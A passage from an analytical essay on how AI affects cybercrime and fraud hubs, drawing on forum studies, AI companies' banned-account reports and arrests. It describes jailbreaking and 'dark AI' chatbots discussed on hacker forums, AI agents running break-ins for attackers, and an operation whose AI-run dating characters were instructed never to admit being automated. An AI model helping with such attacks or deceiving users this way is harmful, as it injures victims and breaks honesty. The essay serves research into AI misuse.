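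OpenAI concluded that scammers were mostly fitting AI into methods they already used. That seems right for Nigeria, although the targeting of Latin America shows how language can stop limiting the choice of victims. Bad English was less of an obstacle than it might seem. In 2015 the fake soldier wrote to Barragán's mother in English, which she read with some help from a translation program, and she bought two rings despite the mistakes in his emails.

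Video calls were an obstacle for scammers posing as someone else. A 14-year-old boy could not pass for a grown white woman on camera, and scammers posing as soldiers always had an excuse for avoiding calls. Yahoo Boys work from ready-made scam templates called "formats". BusinessDay reports that a popular online teacher known as Format Boy now shows viewers how to fake video calls with face-swapping software. Open Measures' *‘Yahoo Boys’ Telegram Channels Adopt AI Tools and New Tactics* (2026) describes Telegram channels that sell "VIP classes" and "AI tools packages".

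Open Measures, a company that tracks harmful content online, looked for channels with "yahoo" in their names. Four of them had published 6,629 posts in 2026, counting posts on any subject, not just AI. The channels show what teachers advertise, and people who sell courses tend to exaggerate what students can do afterwards. But the sellers are the same kind of people who already taught fraud, and for now AI gives them something new to sell rather than replacing them.

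### Phone fraud in India

Indian fraudsters often work by phone. Some call Americans or Britons from city offices, pretending to be technical support. Others work from rural districts such as Jamtara, in the eastern state of Jharkhand. Jamtara became notorious for young men who phone other Indians and pose as bank staff.

India has a large legal call-center industry, so many people there already know how to keep a stranger on the line in English. Fraudulent offices need much the same skills, and their staff also have headsets, scripts and targets. Akshit, for example, had worked in call centers before he ended up in a Cambodian compound. Moving from legal to fraudulent call-center work is easy, which keeps c, the cost of tools and learning, low in the entry condition. Meghna Chakrabarti, the presenter of On Point, remarked that Indian scam operations are almost formal businesses that survive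 partly because police look away or take part. She said this only in passing, but it matches what Barragán told her about Lagos.

OpenAI's October 2025 report includes networks in Cambodia, Myanmar and Nigeria but none in India. Indian fraudsters may still use AI, but people who make a living by talking fluently on the phone need a chatbot less than people who type in a foreign language, and OpenAI doesn't see what fraudsters say on calls. Indian fraudsters also have the most to lose if AI makes fluent English common. AI has begun to do this in text, and Yahoo Boys on Telegram are already discussing voice cloning.

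### Russian-speaking and Romanian hackers

Newcomers to the Russian-speaking hacking scene learn on forums, and ransomware affiliates keep most of each ransom. Lusthaus describes how good schools, scarce legal jobs and corrupt policing encourage hacking. Russia's constitution also forbids extraditing Russian citizens, so hackers who rob foreigners and stay in Russia have little to fear from foreign police. Bruce and colleagues add that corrupt officials may protect some criminals, and that some criminals also work for the state.

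AI seems to help people in these communities who already have skills. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes a Russian-speaking developer who knew the inner workings of Windows well but relied on Claude to write malicious software. Samples appeared on VirusTotal, a website that checks files for viruses, within two hours of Claude producing the code. Another user, active on a Russian-speaking forum, had Claude sort stolen browser data and build profiles of the victims. We can't tell from either case where the person lived, since Russian is widely spoken outside Russia.

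Romania has a more even mix of crimes. Bruce and colleagues calculate a "technicality" score by adding up a country's scores for each type of cybercrime, weighted from +2 for technical products to −2 for money laundering. Romania (10) and India (−6) score near zero, while Russia scores about 140 and Nigeria about −58. Romania's best-known center is Râmnicu Vâlcea, a provincial town that became notorious in the 2000s for fake online auctions. Auction fraud takes little technical skill, and in a small town people could learn it from friends and neighbors.

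Romania is a useful test of how long a hub can outlast the conditions that created it. It joined the European Union in 2007, which made it easier for Romanians to find legal work abroad and for other members' police to get suspects handed over, so both w and q in the entry condition rose. Fourteen years later, the experts still ranked Romania sixth. Some may have been relying on an old reputation, but a community with experienced teachers and established contacts can probably also survive changes that would have kept it from forming.

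### North Korea's remote workers

North Korea has its IT workers use false identities to get remote programming jobs at foreign companies, and their salaries help fund the country's weapons programs. The FBI puts the revenue at hundreds of millions of dollars a year. The entry condition explains little about why these workers take part, because the state selects them and takes the proceeds. The state has to consider how many people it can train and place.

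That number used to depend on years of study at institutions such as Kim Il Sung University and Kim Chaek University of Technology. Anthropic thinks AI has removed this limit. The company banned many accounts whose users held technical jobs but appeared unable to write code, fix errors or send a professional email without Claude.

| Use of Claude | Share of activity |
|---|---|
| Building the visible parts of websites and apps | 61% |
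| Other programming and scripting | 26% |
| Preparing for job interviews | 10% |
| Server-side programming | 3% |

About 80% of the activity appeared to come from people who already had jobs. They used Claude to invent careers, tailor résumés and get help during coding tests. Once hired, they used it to do the work and reply to colleagues. Anthropic's simulated examples include questions about how to use Outlook and what a message about a picnic meant.

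The share of coding requests is weak evidence about skill, because good programmers also have Claude write a lot of their code. A trained worker with several jobs at once might well have it write nearly all of it. The simple questions are better evidence of low skill, since someone with a degree in computing should know how to check whether a programming language is installed. However, Anthropic chose the examples and does not say what share of the users asked such questions. Its data also cover only people who use Claude, so they leave out any North Koreans who work without it.

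Even so, this is the clearest case of AI replacing training that used to take years. The index asked experts to leave out state hackers, but they still ranked North Korea seventh, and relative to its total score its crime is more technical than Russia's. North Korea already had a government that selects the workers, protects them and collects the money. AI has enlarged the pool of workers that government can choose from, but it does not give programmers in other countries a similar organization.

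### What AI evens out

An AI tool that anyone can use makes tools cheaper and skills easier to learn almost everywhere, but it does not change police behavior or, at least directly, pay for legal work. The entry condition therefore predicts that crime will spread to some new places but not others. In this invented example, expected takings are $400 a month everywhere.

| Place | Tools and learning, before → with AI | Expected cost of punishment | Legal pay | Gain from crime, before → with AI | Who enters |
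|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor, existing hub, lenient police | $60 → $40 | $50 | $160 | $290 → $310 | People enter with or without AI |
| Poor, no hub, lenient police | $200 → $60 | $50 | $160 | $150 → $290 | People enter only with AI |
| Poor, no hub, strict police | $200 → $60 | $200 | $160 | $0 → $140 | Nobody |
| Rich, no hub, lenient police | $200 → $60 | $50 | $2,000 | $150 → $290 | Nobody |

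AI matters most in the second row, where legal pay is low and the police are lenient but nobody nearby could teach fraud or hacking. Once these skills are easy to learn everywhere, differences in pay and policing explain more of where fraud and hacking are concentrated than before.

There is little sign of new hubs so far. The 2025 company reports mostly describe places already known for this work, such as Nigeria, Cambodia and North Korea. One partial exception is a ransomware seller in the United Kingdom, which ranks eighth in the index but scores only 5 for technical products. Anthropic believes the seller could not have built the product without Claude. But investigators tend to look where they have found criminals before, and earlier public reporting led them to some of the North Korean accounts. A small group in an unexpected country could therefore go unnoticed for a long time.

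Friends also provide things that a chatbot does not. Aziz needed someone to suggest fraud before he needed to learn how to do it. A friend with a new phone is proof that the work can pay, and may know which formats are working and who buys gift cards. Only three of the 50 convicted men had learned mainly online. The 50 men's crimes date from 2024 or earlier, so a similar set of files from 2026 might include more who taught themselves with a chatbot.

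### Moving the money

Scammers can now move small sums out of the victim's country quite easily. Barragán explains that victims buy gift cards and send photographs of the codes. The scammer sells each code for part of its value to online vendors, who are usually Chinese. The vendors resell it, for example to gamers in China who want to get around the state's internet controls. A teenager in Lagos can do this without a banker, and usually doesn't know where the card ends up.

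Moving larger sums requires people with bank accounts, but not necessarily in the fraudster's own country. The experts in the index named 63 countries as leading sources of money laundering and only 41 for technical products. The UK's score for laundering, 21.6, was by far its highest. Some experts were unsure whether to name the country where a scheme's organizers live or the one where the cash is withdrawn, which may have lengthened the list. Still, it makes sense to launder money near the victims' banks, so laundering ties fraud to certain places. An LLM can write a message to a money mule, but it cannot open an account for one without getting past the bank's checks.

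Protection from arrest is much harder to get from a distance than a chatbot. A Yahoo Boy can bribe a policeman in Ikotun and a Russian hacker can stay in Russia, but neither option helps someone in another country who uses the same chatbot.

But whole organizations can move. On 19 December 2024 the EFCC arrested 792 people in Lagos for cryptocurrency, investment and romance fraud. In February 2026 a court convicted two Chinese nationals from that group on charges involving 3.4 billion naira, about $2 million, according to allAfrica's *Nigeria* (2026). The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre reports that Nigeria has also jailed nine Chinese nationals in a case about recruiting local people into online crime.

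Such operators bring their own methods and managers and hire workers locally. Lagos has many young people who speak English and earn little, and some already know how to run a scam. If AI had made location unimportant by 2024, there would have been little reason to gather hundreds of people there. The operators may also have misjudged the police. An officer can empty a teenager's bank account without attracting notice, but an operation with 792 people is hard to hide from a federal agency.

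## What hacker forums show about newcomers and AI

People who want to get into hacking or online fraud but know nobody in the trade often start on a forum. If chatbots were turning beginners into capable criminals, some of those beginners should appear there. Hughes and colleagues searched threads from November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, to 10 July 2026 and found hardly any. AI had made some kinds of spam and fraud easier to run in bulk, but the people who benefited most from AI coding tools could usually code already.

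### Two possible futures

Hughes and colleagues describe two scenarios, one of large change and one of small, as the limits of what might happen, not as forecasts. In the large-change scenario, one person uses AI agents to do work that used to take a gang, from running servers to answering customers. They call this the "stand-alone complex", a name from the anime series Ghost in the Shell. Fewer jobs would remain for people, and operators would compete harder for the same infected computers and customers.

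This small change has been called "vibercrime", after vibe coding, which means describing a program to an AI in plain language and using the code it writes without much checking. Beginners and experts both code this way, but cybercriminals still rent the same tools and commit the same crimes. Skilled programmers can maintain more projects at once. More beginners enter the trade, and many of them sell fragile programs they do not understand.

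In the entry condition, the large change would mainly raise R, because one person could reach many more victims and keep all the takings. The small change would mainly lower c.

### What the researchers read

The researchers searched CrimeBB, Cambridge's archive of forum posts, for words such as "GPT", "Claude", "prompt" and "model", and kept every thread with a matching post. That gave them 808,526 threads, of which 97,895 had started between 1 November 2022 and 10 December 2025. Two of the researchers read 3,203 of these: 300 picked at random, 300 picked from across the range of topics, and 2,603 that an open-weight LLM had labeled as being about AI-assisted coding or hacking. One of the two also read more than 20,000 other discussions.

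The LLM put the other 95,292 threads, or 97.3%, under "other". This category could include threads about AI and crime, because the labels covered only coding and hacking. A thread about writing romance scams with ChatGPT belonged there, as did any thread that matched only because someone mentioned a phone model. The LLM also marked 1.9% of threads as being by people using AI coding tools, but Hughes and colleagues found that it nearly always chose the wrong label from the four it had for AI coding. About 80% of the 2,603 threads did concern the subject in some way, or about 2% of the whole sample.

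The researchers drew a new sample for 2026, which runs to 10 July and contains 175,290 threads. Its last seven months added nearly 80% as many threads as the previous three years, which may reflect more talk about AI or just a larger collection of forums. The researchers read only 575 threads for this update, so their account of 2026 is less certain than for the earlier years.

### Why beginners gained little

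Finished scripts circulate on the forums and, like rented services, spare a beginner much of the work that AI might do, which leaves AI less room to lower c. But sellers tend to give a script away only once it has stopped working well, so a beginner who could write fresh code with AI would have an advantage over one with an old free script.

Few beginners seem able to do that. One forum user tried ten email-sorting scripts from the web before ChatGPT wrote one that worked the first time. But for criminal tools, users say you need to know enough about code to see which part has failed, or you can't ask the AI to fix it. When someone posted a recipe for getting a known malicious program past Windows Defender with DeepSeek's help, a more experienced user replied that criminals who worked this way would make security analysts' jobs easy. Hughes and colleagues also think guardrails slow beginners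 down.

People also join forums for company and status. A chatbot can explain how an attack works, but it cannot give them status among their peers. Users complained about AI-written replies because they had come to talk to people. Many of the long threads about "dark AI" (chatbots advertised as having no guardrails) were speculation and shared fun. On this view, newcomers learn crime from other people and value the contact as much as the knowledge, so a better source of knowledge does not replace the forum. The experience of the convicted Nigerian romance fraudsters fits this view well, since most had learned from friends.

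This argument better explains why people stay on forums than why they come. In *All the Pieces Matter!*, Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues (2026) studied nine hacking and fraud boards on Dread, a large English-language forum on the dark web, from February 2018 to January 2026. About 91% of the 50,761 accounts kept to one or two kinds of activity, such as hacking or money laundering. These accounts typically posted two messages and became inactive within a day. Some of their users may have kept reading without posting or opened new accounts, but many probably came with a question. Chatbots can now answer many of those questions.

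From January 2026, Hughes and colleagues saw forum users adopt Claude for coding on a large scale, mostly for ordinary parts of an illegal business such as websites and administration. Newcomers complained that they could not get useful results. Other users announced finished programs and then complained that nobody would pay for them, which suggests that writing software had not been their main obstacle.

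Hughes and colleagues also changed their wording. In the abstract of the version for a June 2026 workshop, they wrote that even complaining about the "vibercriminal" might overstate the disruption. The later version drops that remark and describes wide adoption that benefits people with skills. The headline of the University of Edinburgh's press release about the study, *AI fails to make inroads with cybercriminals*, is therefore out of date, though the finding about beginners still stands.

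### Where AI caught on

Hughes and colleagues found that AI adoption was highest in schemes that earn very little per attempt and already depended on automation. One is search spam, in which people fill websites with text, push them up Google's rankings and collect advertising money. Since 2024, spammers have complained of falling income, partly because Google now puts AI summaries above the results. Many responded by having LLMs write more pages. Producing these pages still takes work, because Google ranks sites lower if they look machine-made. One user wrote each paragraph himself and had ChatGPT expand it.

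Owners of social media bots use AI to make the accounts behave less like machines. Discussion of "phone farms" also increased in 2026. These are racks of real phones that get around platforms' limits on how many accounts one device can run. Some users also try to get chatbots to recommend their products by planting mentions of them on Reddit, which AI companies use as a source.

Forum users report mixed results with AI in romance fraud and in the related business of selling sexual chat while posing as someone else. One said he answered customers in a cloned voice and made live deepfake video calls to the few who wanted proof. Another said people could tell an AI was handling the messages as soon as they asked a complicated question. Several thought the market was shrinking because lonely people now talk to chatbots directly. Some sellers have responded by offering a real person at a higher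 price, so cheap AI conversation may raise the value of human conversation in part of this trade.

Forum users also sell AI-generated fake nude images of real women. In 2023 one seller charged $1 for a picture or $75 for 90. The seller needed enough skill to build the service with three partners, but buyers need none. Cybercrime-as-a-service commonly divides skill this way.

### Six stages of a new criminal method

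Search spammers adopted AI quickly, but malware developers did not. *Silicon den*, by Anderson, Clayton and colleagues, helps explain the difference with a model that treats criminals as people running small technology companies. Once the preconditions for a new method exist, criminals have to overcome barriers to entry, find a way to scale and deal with bottlenecks. Growth is easier while defenders are absent or ineffective. Eventually the method reaches saturation, when there are too many competitors or too few victims. Light Blue Touchpaper adds that criminals cannot raise money from investors, so they have to pay for new products out of profits.

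The table uses the findings of Hughes and colleagues to place AI at each stage.

| Stage | Search spam and bots | Malicious software and break-ins |
|---|---|---|
| Preconditions | Advertisers already paid for visits, and AI made text almost free | Companies' own AI systems and AI-written websites may offer new targets, but forum users have barely exploited them |
| Barriers to entry | AI removes most of the writing | Finished scripts had already lowered the barrier, and AI code still needs someone who can test it |
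| Paths to scale | More pages and more accounts per person | Rented services already provide scale, and almost nobody discusses AI agents that run them |
| Bottlenecks | Editing, phones and internet connections that look like a household's | Hosting, customer service and cashing out |
| Defenders | AI helps disguise automated activity from Google and the platforms | No credible reports that AI makes programs harder to detect |
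| Saturation | Income per page falls as everyone produces more | New programs find no buyers, and prices for software work drop |

AI helps most with two of these stages, scaling up and hiding from defenders, and this mainly benefits people who already have accounts, phones and a method that makes some money. Beginners can start more easily, but they then face the same bottlenecks as everyone else, in a market that established operators are already flooding. In the entry condition, c and R both fall. In the model, this would change if AI agents could handle hosting, customers and payments. They would remove the dull work that Collier and colleagues described, and the stand-alone complex would become much more realistic.

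### Other readings of the forums

A smaller study of an earlier period reached similar conclusions. For *What hackers talk about when they talk about AI*, Dupont, Whelan and Paquette (2026) narrowed 12,707 threads from an AI search tool to 163 conversations, held on 21 forums from January to July 2025, and tagged them by theme. Misuse of ordinary AI products accounted for 24.4% of the tags, and half of that was jailbreaking, or tricking a model into ignoring its guardrails. The market for criminal AI tools made up 22.8%, and doubts and worries 17.6%. Schneier (2026) brought the paper to wider notice in *How Hackers Are Thinking About AI*.

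Those criminal tools are poor value for beginners. Forum users named 27 of them, but only six came up more than twice, and experienced users dismissed several as scams or as a jailbroken ChatGPT under another name. Hughes and colleagues quote the apparent developers of one tool admitting that it was only an unrestricted chatbot. The researchers also saw more sellers offering fake access to Claude in 2026. Some newcomers who hope to make money with AI are therefore defrauded themselves.

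Dupont and colleagues conclude that criminal use of AI was still at a stage of "experimental curiosity" in early 2025, with a small core of innovators who found it more promising for scams than for malware. But their sample includes few beginners. Forty-five percent of the threads came from XSS and Exploit.in, which vet their members, and none came from HackForums, their example of a beginners' platform. They also left out threads about fake pornographic images because these came mainly from low-level forums, where Hughes and colleagues found that such images were one of the few thriving AI businesses.

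The skilled users who say AI doesn't help beginners are not neutral either. One programmer told the others that AI lacks the new ways of thinking that good malicious software requires, but added that he was probably trying to protect his own job. Another user with a little experience found that AI saved a huge amount of time and was frightened by what a beginner might do with it. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybercriminals Are Worried About AI Taking Their Jobs Too*, the security firm Sophos found the same division in 2026, after Anthropic launched Claude Mythos Preview, a model good at finding security flaws. Some users thought executives were overreacting, and others expected AI to take money from people who write malicious software by hand. Forum users also fear for their legal jobs, and Hughes and colleagues suggest that layoffs could push skilled developers into crime.

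AI terms appear in 1,102 of 373,024 posts and comments on the Dread boards, or 0.30%. The hacking board accounts for 62% of these, while the boards on banks and money laundering together have eight. Only about 1% of messages on the hacking board mention AI, although Sundriyal and colleagues write that it "saturates" the boards where people share knowledge. These counts come from a word search, which misses people who use AI without saying so.

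### People who do not post

All three studies rely on conversations that researchers can see. They leave out captives in the compounds and most large-scale commercial fraud, which Hughes and colleagues think professional groups run in private. Newcomers may also have moved to Telegram, Discord or YouTube. An unknown number of posts come from undercover analysts, who have to join in to keep their accounts.

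Hughes and colleagues reply that if AI worked well for criminals, forums would be full of guides and tools for sale, as happened with earlier methods. That argument is good for anything scarce but weaker for AI, because nobody can sell a beginner something that an ordinary subscription already does. In their own data, when users asked for bots that browse online shops like a person, others told them to use the AI companies' own agents, and no market for such bots developed.

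Thread counts are not much help either. Discussion of AI-written articles peaked early and then declined, which Hughes and colleagues take as a sign that the method worked and people no longer needed to discuss it. Discussion of dark AI also declined, which they attribute to the product failing. Both interpretations are plausible because the researchers had read the threads. But if beginners stopped asking for help with code, the counts alone would not show whether they had given up or were asking a chatbot.

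A better test would follow people instead of threads. Researchers could compare accounts opened in 2021 with accounts opened in 2026, measuring how many went on to sell a tool or describe a working attack and how long they took. If AI helps newcomers, more of the 2026 group should do one of these things, or do it sooner.

Even this would miss people who learned from a chatbot and never joined a forum. Some of them appear in AI companies' records instead. Those records include people with little skill who got much further than the beginners in these threads, such as the British ransomware seller Anthropic described.

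## What AI companies' records of banned accounts show

Unlike forum researchers, AI companies can see what people ask a model to do and how far they get with its help. But Anthropic's records of banned accounts leave out most beginners who tried and failed and contain almost nothing about income, so they are better evidence that some newcomers can now attack companies than that many can make a living from it.

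### How Anthropic scored 832 accounts

In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) analyzed 832 accounts that their employer, Anthropic, banned for hacking-related misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. They summarized what each user did and matched it to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalog of hackers' techniques. Two thirds of the users had Claude help write malicious software. Four fifths used Claude Code, an AI programming agent that can run commands by itself.

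Guru and colleagues gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100 by adding three parts: how threatening the user is, how much Claude contributed to the harm the user wanted, and the actual or possible damage. Risk formulas in security usually multiply their parts instead, because an attack fails if any one of them is missing.

In an invented example, each part runs from 0 to 1 and counts equally. A beginner playing with a coding agent accidentally produces a program that spreads from computer to computer. The case gets 0 for threat because there was no bad intent, 0.9 for Claude's contribution and 0.6 for possible damage. Multiplying the three gives 0, while averaging them gives 0.5, or 50 out of 100. A criminal who has built working malware but has no known victim might get 0.8, 0.7 and 0 for the same parts, which also multiply to 0 and average to 50 out of 100.

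Anthropic wants to notice both people, so adding makes sense for its purposes. But a high score doesn't prove that anyone lost anything, and scores can rise without a rise in crime.

### Skill and risk

The share of accounts at medium risk or above rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues see a real shift toward riskier work, with more people using Claude inside networks they have already entered. But they concede that Anthropic may also have become better at spotting serious hackers, which would raise the share even if nobody behaved differently. Claude also improved during the year, which could raise the part of the risk score that measures its own contribution.

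They also write that the number of people using AI for hacking is growing. That may well be true, but percentages within a selected group of banned accounts cannot show it.

Technical skill was a poor guide to risk. Skill is part of the risk score, so Guru and colleagues removed it and compared it with the rest of the score. The correlation was 0.28, so skill accounts for about 8% of the variation in that remainder. ITPro's *These sorts of post-compromise techniques used to be restricted* reports that the least skilled users tried about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20.

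Part of this result may come from how Guru and colleagues chose accounts, which needed enough detail to match to the catalog. A beginner who asked for malicious code, could not get it to run and gave up would leave little detail. The beginners in the study are therefore probably the ones who got furthest, which makes skill look less important than it is. A person's skill is also hard to judge from conversations in which Claude does the work, and errors in that judgment would weaken the correlation further.

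Only 54 accounts, or 6.5%, used Claude to move from one machine to another inside a victim's network. This stage traditionally takes experience, because the attacker has to react to an unfamiliar system. These accounts had an average risk score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all accounts, and Guru and colleagues call this use of Claude the strongest marker of a high-risk user. However, they appear to give such techniques extra weight in the score, which may explain part of the difference. Most people in the study used Claude to prepare attacks, a stage at which finished scripts and rented services already helped beginners.

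The study has no comparison group, such as hackers who worked without AI, used another company's model or were not detected by Anthropic. Guru and colleagues can therefore rank the users Anthropic caught, but they cannot estimate how many people became hackers because of Claude. Anthropic also designed and applied the score itself.

### What the banned users could do before

The case that looks most like a beginner's comes from Anthropic's August 2025 report. Someone in the UK had been advertising ransomware on forums including Dread, CryptBB and Nulled since at least January 2025. The basic program cost $400, a kit with a control panel for managing victims cost $800, and a tool for hiding programs from antivirus software cost $1,200. Judging from the conversations, Anthropic believes the seller could not write the encryption or fix faults without Claude. Trouble fixing faults is better evidence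 of low skill than heavy use of Claude would be.

Anthropic reports the seller's prices but not how many kits were sold. A full-time minimum-wage job in Britain paid roughly $2,600 a month in 2025, so the seller would have needed to sell three or four of the $800 kits a month to match it. LockBit, an established name, was offering access to its software for about $500. Claude may have solved the seller's programming problem without making it easier to find customers.

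Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers operations the company shut down between December 2025 and August 2026. The hackers used its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, not the more restricted Fable and Mythos. Anthropic warns that the cases are the most notable it has found and "aren't typical misuse".

Some cases involve suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a collective known for stealing companies' data and demanding money not to publish it. A French-speaking member downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and used software to search them for access keys that developers had left in the code. Another affiliate took more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 organizations in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. Anthropic says that operators often do not understand the systems they are stealing from and leave the details to the AI.

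These people were apparently not new to crime. Anthropic calls them advanced, and they seem to have belonged to an operation that already knew how to turn stolen data into money. AI made their work faster and extended its reach. The only earnings Anthropic mentions are $2,000 and $5,000 that one attacker claimed to have collected from two victims by reporting security flaws through their official reward programs, while also extorting them.

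A second case is closer to a lone newcomer. In spring 2026 a French-speaking hacktivist (someone who hacks for political reasons) attacked European political parties, media and think tanks. The hacktivist got into at least 14 of 42 targets, partly through a previously undocumented flaw in the website software WordPress, using an attack that Claude helped write, and then built a site where anyone could search by name for people connected to the targeted movement.

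Anthropic presents the case as an example of AI turning "low-level" hacktivists into serious threats, but it does not describe what this person could do before. The hacktivist built a custom tool for finding other people's AI access keys and ran the campaign on stolen keys for a month. That suggests some programming experience, unless Claude wrote the tool too. The entry condition still applies, but R was political rather than financial, and little of c was money because the victims of the key theft paid for the AI.

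The third case involves a Chinese-speaking group that targeted about 50 organizations, including government agencies. Two members were undergraduates in the school of computer and communication engineering at a university in Hunan. One had interned at the Chinese security company Sangfor and was interviewing for an offensive hacking job at another, QiAnXin. The group had Claude search around the clock for unknown flaws in security products, and one of these searches found more than a dozen possible flaws in a month. Without AI, this work takes skilled specialists a great deal of time.

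The students had training, contacts and the prospect of a legal job using the same skills. Anthropic does not report that they earned anything. They may have expected the work to help their careers, since the kind of employer that was interviewing one of them values a record of finding flaws.

Anthropic titles its discussion of these trends "Sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers". CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* has a similar headline but quotes the warning that the cases are not typical. The cases support the claim that a few people can now do the work of many. They are weaker evidence about what people with no background can do, because the affiliates and the students had some background and the hacktivist's is unknown.

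### Arrests in South Korea and Japan

Police records can fill some of these gaps, because investigators learn who a suspect is. In October 2026 Seoul police announced the arrest of seven people accused of stealing 8.2 million personal records from about 90 organizations, including hospitals and private academies, over 13 months. The case is useful because the alleged ringleader, a 32-year-old, started using AI agents partway through.

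According to the Taiwanese news report *南韓首偵AI輔助駭客案 七人遭捕竊逾800萬筆個資* (何, 2026), the hacker looked for weaknesses with an ordinary website scanner until late August 2026. He then added an AI coding agent and Artex, a system that carries out test break-ins by itself, and got into 60 companies in 44 days. That leaves about 30 organizations for the previous 12 months, so his pace rose from two or three a month to about 41, roughly sixteen times as fast. AI may not explain the whole increase, because he also had a year's practice by then and may have picked easier victims.

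The headline of a Korean newspaper report, *‘누구나 해킹’ 현실화… 비전공자가 AI로 개인정보 820만건 탈취* (유, 2026), presents the case as "anyone can hack" becoming reality. The ringleader had no computing degree. He had studied arts and sports, and he told police that he learned hacking from YouTube and blogs. But he had experience from working at a security company from 2019 to 2022, where his job was to carry out mock attacks.

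Three weeks before the arrests became public, President Lee Jae Myung said that people without special skills could now hack with ease. He was talking about breaches at several banks that officials link to Artex (Smalley, 2026, *South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks*). The ringleader's history is a reason not to treat those breaches as evidence of what beginners can do until the bank hackers are identified.

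The seven suspects demanded 360 million won, about $272,000, from 38 organizations, according to The Korea Times' *Cybercrime ring busted over AI-powered data theft targeting hospitals, businesses* (2026). Parzl (2026) reports in *KI-Hacker erbeutet 8,2 Millionen Datensätze für nur 210 Dollar*, on a small German news site, that they received $210 in ransom, a figure that needs confirmation. If it is right, AI would have reduced the labor in the entry condition's c by letting the group break in sixteen times as fast, but s × R would have stayed close to zero because hardly anyone paid.

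A 15-year-old in Japan allegedly used ChatGPT to develop software that disrupted an anime streaming service and deleted more than 46,000 accounts, according to IBTimes UK's *How a 15-Year-Old Used ChatGPT to Wipe 46,812 Accounts* (2026). The charge is obstructing a business, not theft or extortion. Teenagers broke into systems for fun long before ChatGPT, and one case cannot show whether more of them do so now.

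*Amateur Hacker Used Claude And OpenAI Agents To Hack 14 Companies* (Kashif, 2026) describes another apparent beginner. *AI Let An Amateur Hacker Breach 14 Companies With Incredibly Simple Prompts* (Ahmed, 2026) adds that AI did not cover up all of the amateur's mistakes. The hacktivist Anthropic described also got into 14 organizations, so this could be the same person.

The mistakes affect q, the chance of punishment. A beginner with an AI agent can attack many companies before learning what traces an attack leaves. Even the French-speaking ShinyHunters affiliate exposed a server's address and the passwords to several tools. AI may therefore draw in newcomers who are easier to catch than the people who used to do this work, at least until agents also become good at hiding their users.

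### A dating service staffed mostly by AI

The fraud case in Anthropic's September report involved an app studio in China that built more than 20 dating apps, promised users real people, and filled the apps with characters run by Claude. In two weeks of April 2026, more than 4,700 of these characters talked with at least 25,000 people and sent about 2.36 million messages. At 2,000 messages a day per person, the generous figure used earlier to compare costs, sending that many messages would take about 84 full-time chat workers.

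Insiders in the compound study reported no AI that ran weeks of friendly conversation alone, but this operation came much closer to doing so. Its characters worked without supervision, followed a fixed sequence of conversational stages and had instructions never to admit that they were automated. But the apps sold coins that users spent on messages, so the studio made its money from many small purchases. It did not need closers or the kind of trust that gets someone to invest their savings. Anthropic does not report how much money the operation made.

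The studio still hired people. About one profile in four belonged to a gig worker, who handled what Claude could not do, such as live video calls and following users on social media. For text chats, a smaller AI model suggested three replies and the worker tapped one. The studio paid by the message, call or follow. These workers needed less writing skill than the chat workers in the compounds, but more willingness to appear on camera. Nothing in Anthropic's description suggests that anyone held them captive.

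Other scammers can rent this kind of help. Anthropic's 2025 report describes a Telegram bot that wrote messages for romance scams and had more than 10,000 monthly users. The bot advertised Claude as its model with high emotional intelligence. Its customers did not need to know how to use Claude or have a Claude account.

### Why the forums look different

Researchers who studied forums found few beginners who gained much from AI, but Anthropic's records include several people with little apparent skill who did. The two sources cover different people and periods, and they count different things as help.

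| | Forum study | 832 banned accounts | September 2026 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who appears | People who post and mention AI | Claude users whom Anthropic caught and could describe in detail | Operations that Anthropic found most notable |
| Period | November 2022 to July 2026, with far less reading for 2026 | March 2025 to March 2026 | December 2025 to August 2026 |
| AI tools | Mostly chatbots, then coding agents | Mostly Claude Code | Often groups of agents working in parallel |
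| What counts as AI helping | Newcomers gain abilities, or criminal business changes | Claude contributes to the harm a user wants | An attack becomes faster, larger or deeper |
| Who is missing | People who ask a chatbot and never post | People who gave up, went unnoticed or used other models | Ordinary misuse |

The difference in coverage could explain much of the conflict. Suppose one in 1,000 beginners who try AI produces a working attack. If 100,000 try, 100 would succeed, enough to fill several company reports. Yet the 300 threads that Hughes and colleagues picked at random would have about a 74% chance of including none of them, even if each thread came from a different beginner.

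The British seller shows how one person can look different in each source. The seller advertised on forums during the period that Hughes and colleagues studied, but an advertisement for ransomware need not mention AI. The researchers searched for AI terms, so they would have missed a listing without them even if their archive included those forums. Only Anthropic could see whether a person or an AI model had written the program.

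Dates and model generations explain another part of the difference. Forum users complained that beginners could not tell which part of an AI-written program had failed. An agent such as Claude Code, which Anthropic introduced in 2025, can run the program, read the error and try again. That should have lowered the skill barrier, though some newcomers were still complaining about useless results in 2026. The 60 Korean break-ins came after the last forum thread the researchers read, so the study doesn't cover beginners' use of tools like Artex.

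Anthropic counts it as uplift when AI helps an experienced hacker work faster, and so would the definition used here. Hughes and colleagues were more interested in whether AI changes who can take part in cybercrime. Most of the well-documented cases, including the Korean ringleader and the Hunan students, do not bear on that question because the people involved already had relevant experience.

Hughes and colleagues found that people who could already code gained most from AI, whereas the low correlation in Anthropic's data suggests that skill matters little. Hughes and colleagues' finding, which comes from forums, is probably closer to the truth for people deciding whether to start, because Anthropic's figure leaves out many beginners who failed. That may not remain the case, since there is little forum evidence for 2026 and agents are taking over more of the steps at which beginners used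 to fail.

AI companies hold the data that would do most to settle this. Anthropic could take every new account that asks for help with an attack in a given month, including those abandoned after an hour, and let outside researchers rate each user's skill from the first few requests. Following the same accounts for several months would show how far people at each skill level get, and repeating this after each major model release would show whether beginners are catching up. Companies could also give the researchers the forum names that banned users mention, so the researchers could check when those people first appeared in the underground and what they could do then.

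A laboratory trial could measure uplift directly by giving beginners a practice network to break into, letting a random half use an AI agent, and comparing the results. It would not show whether the beginners would commit a crime or get anyone to pay.

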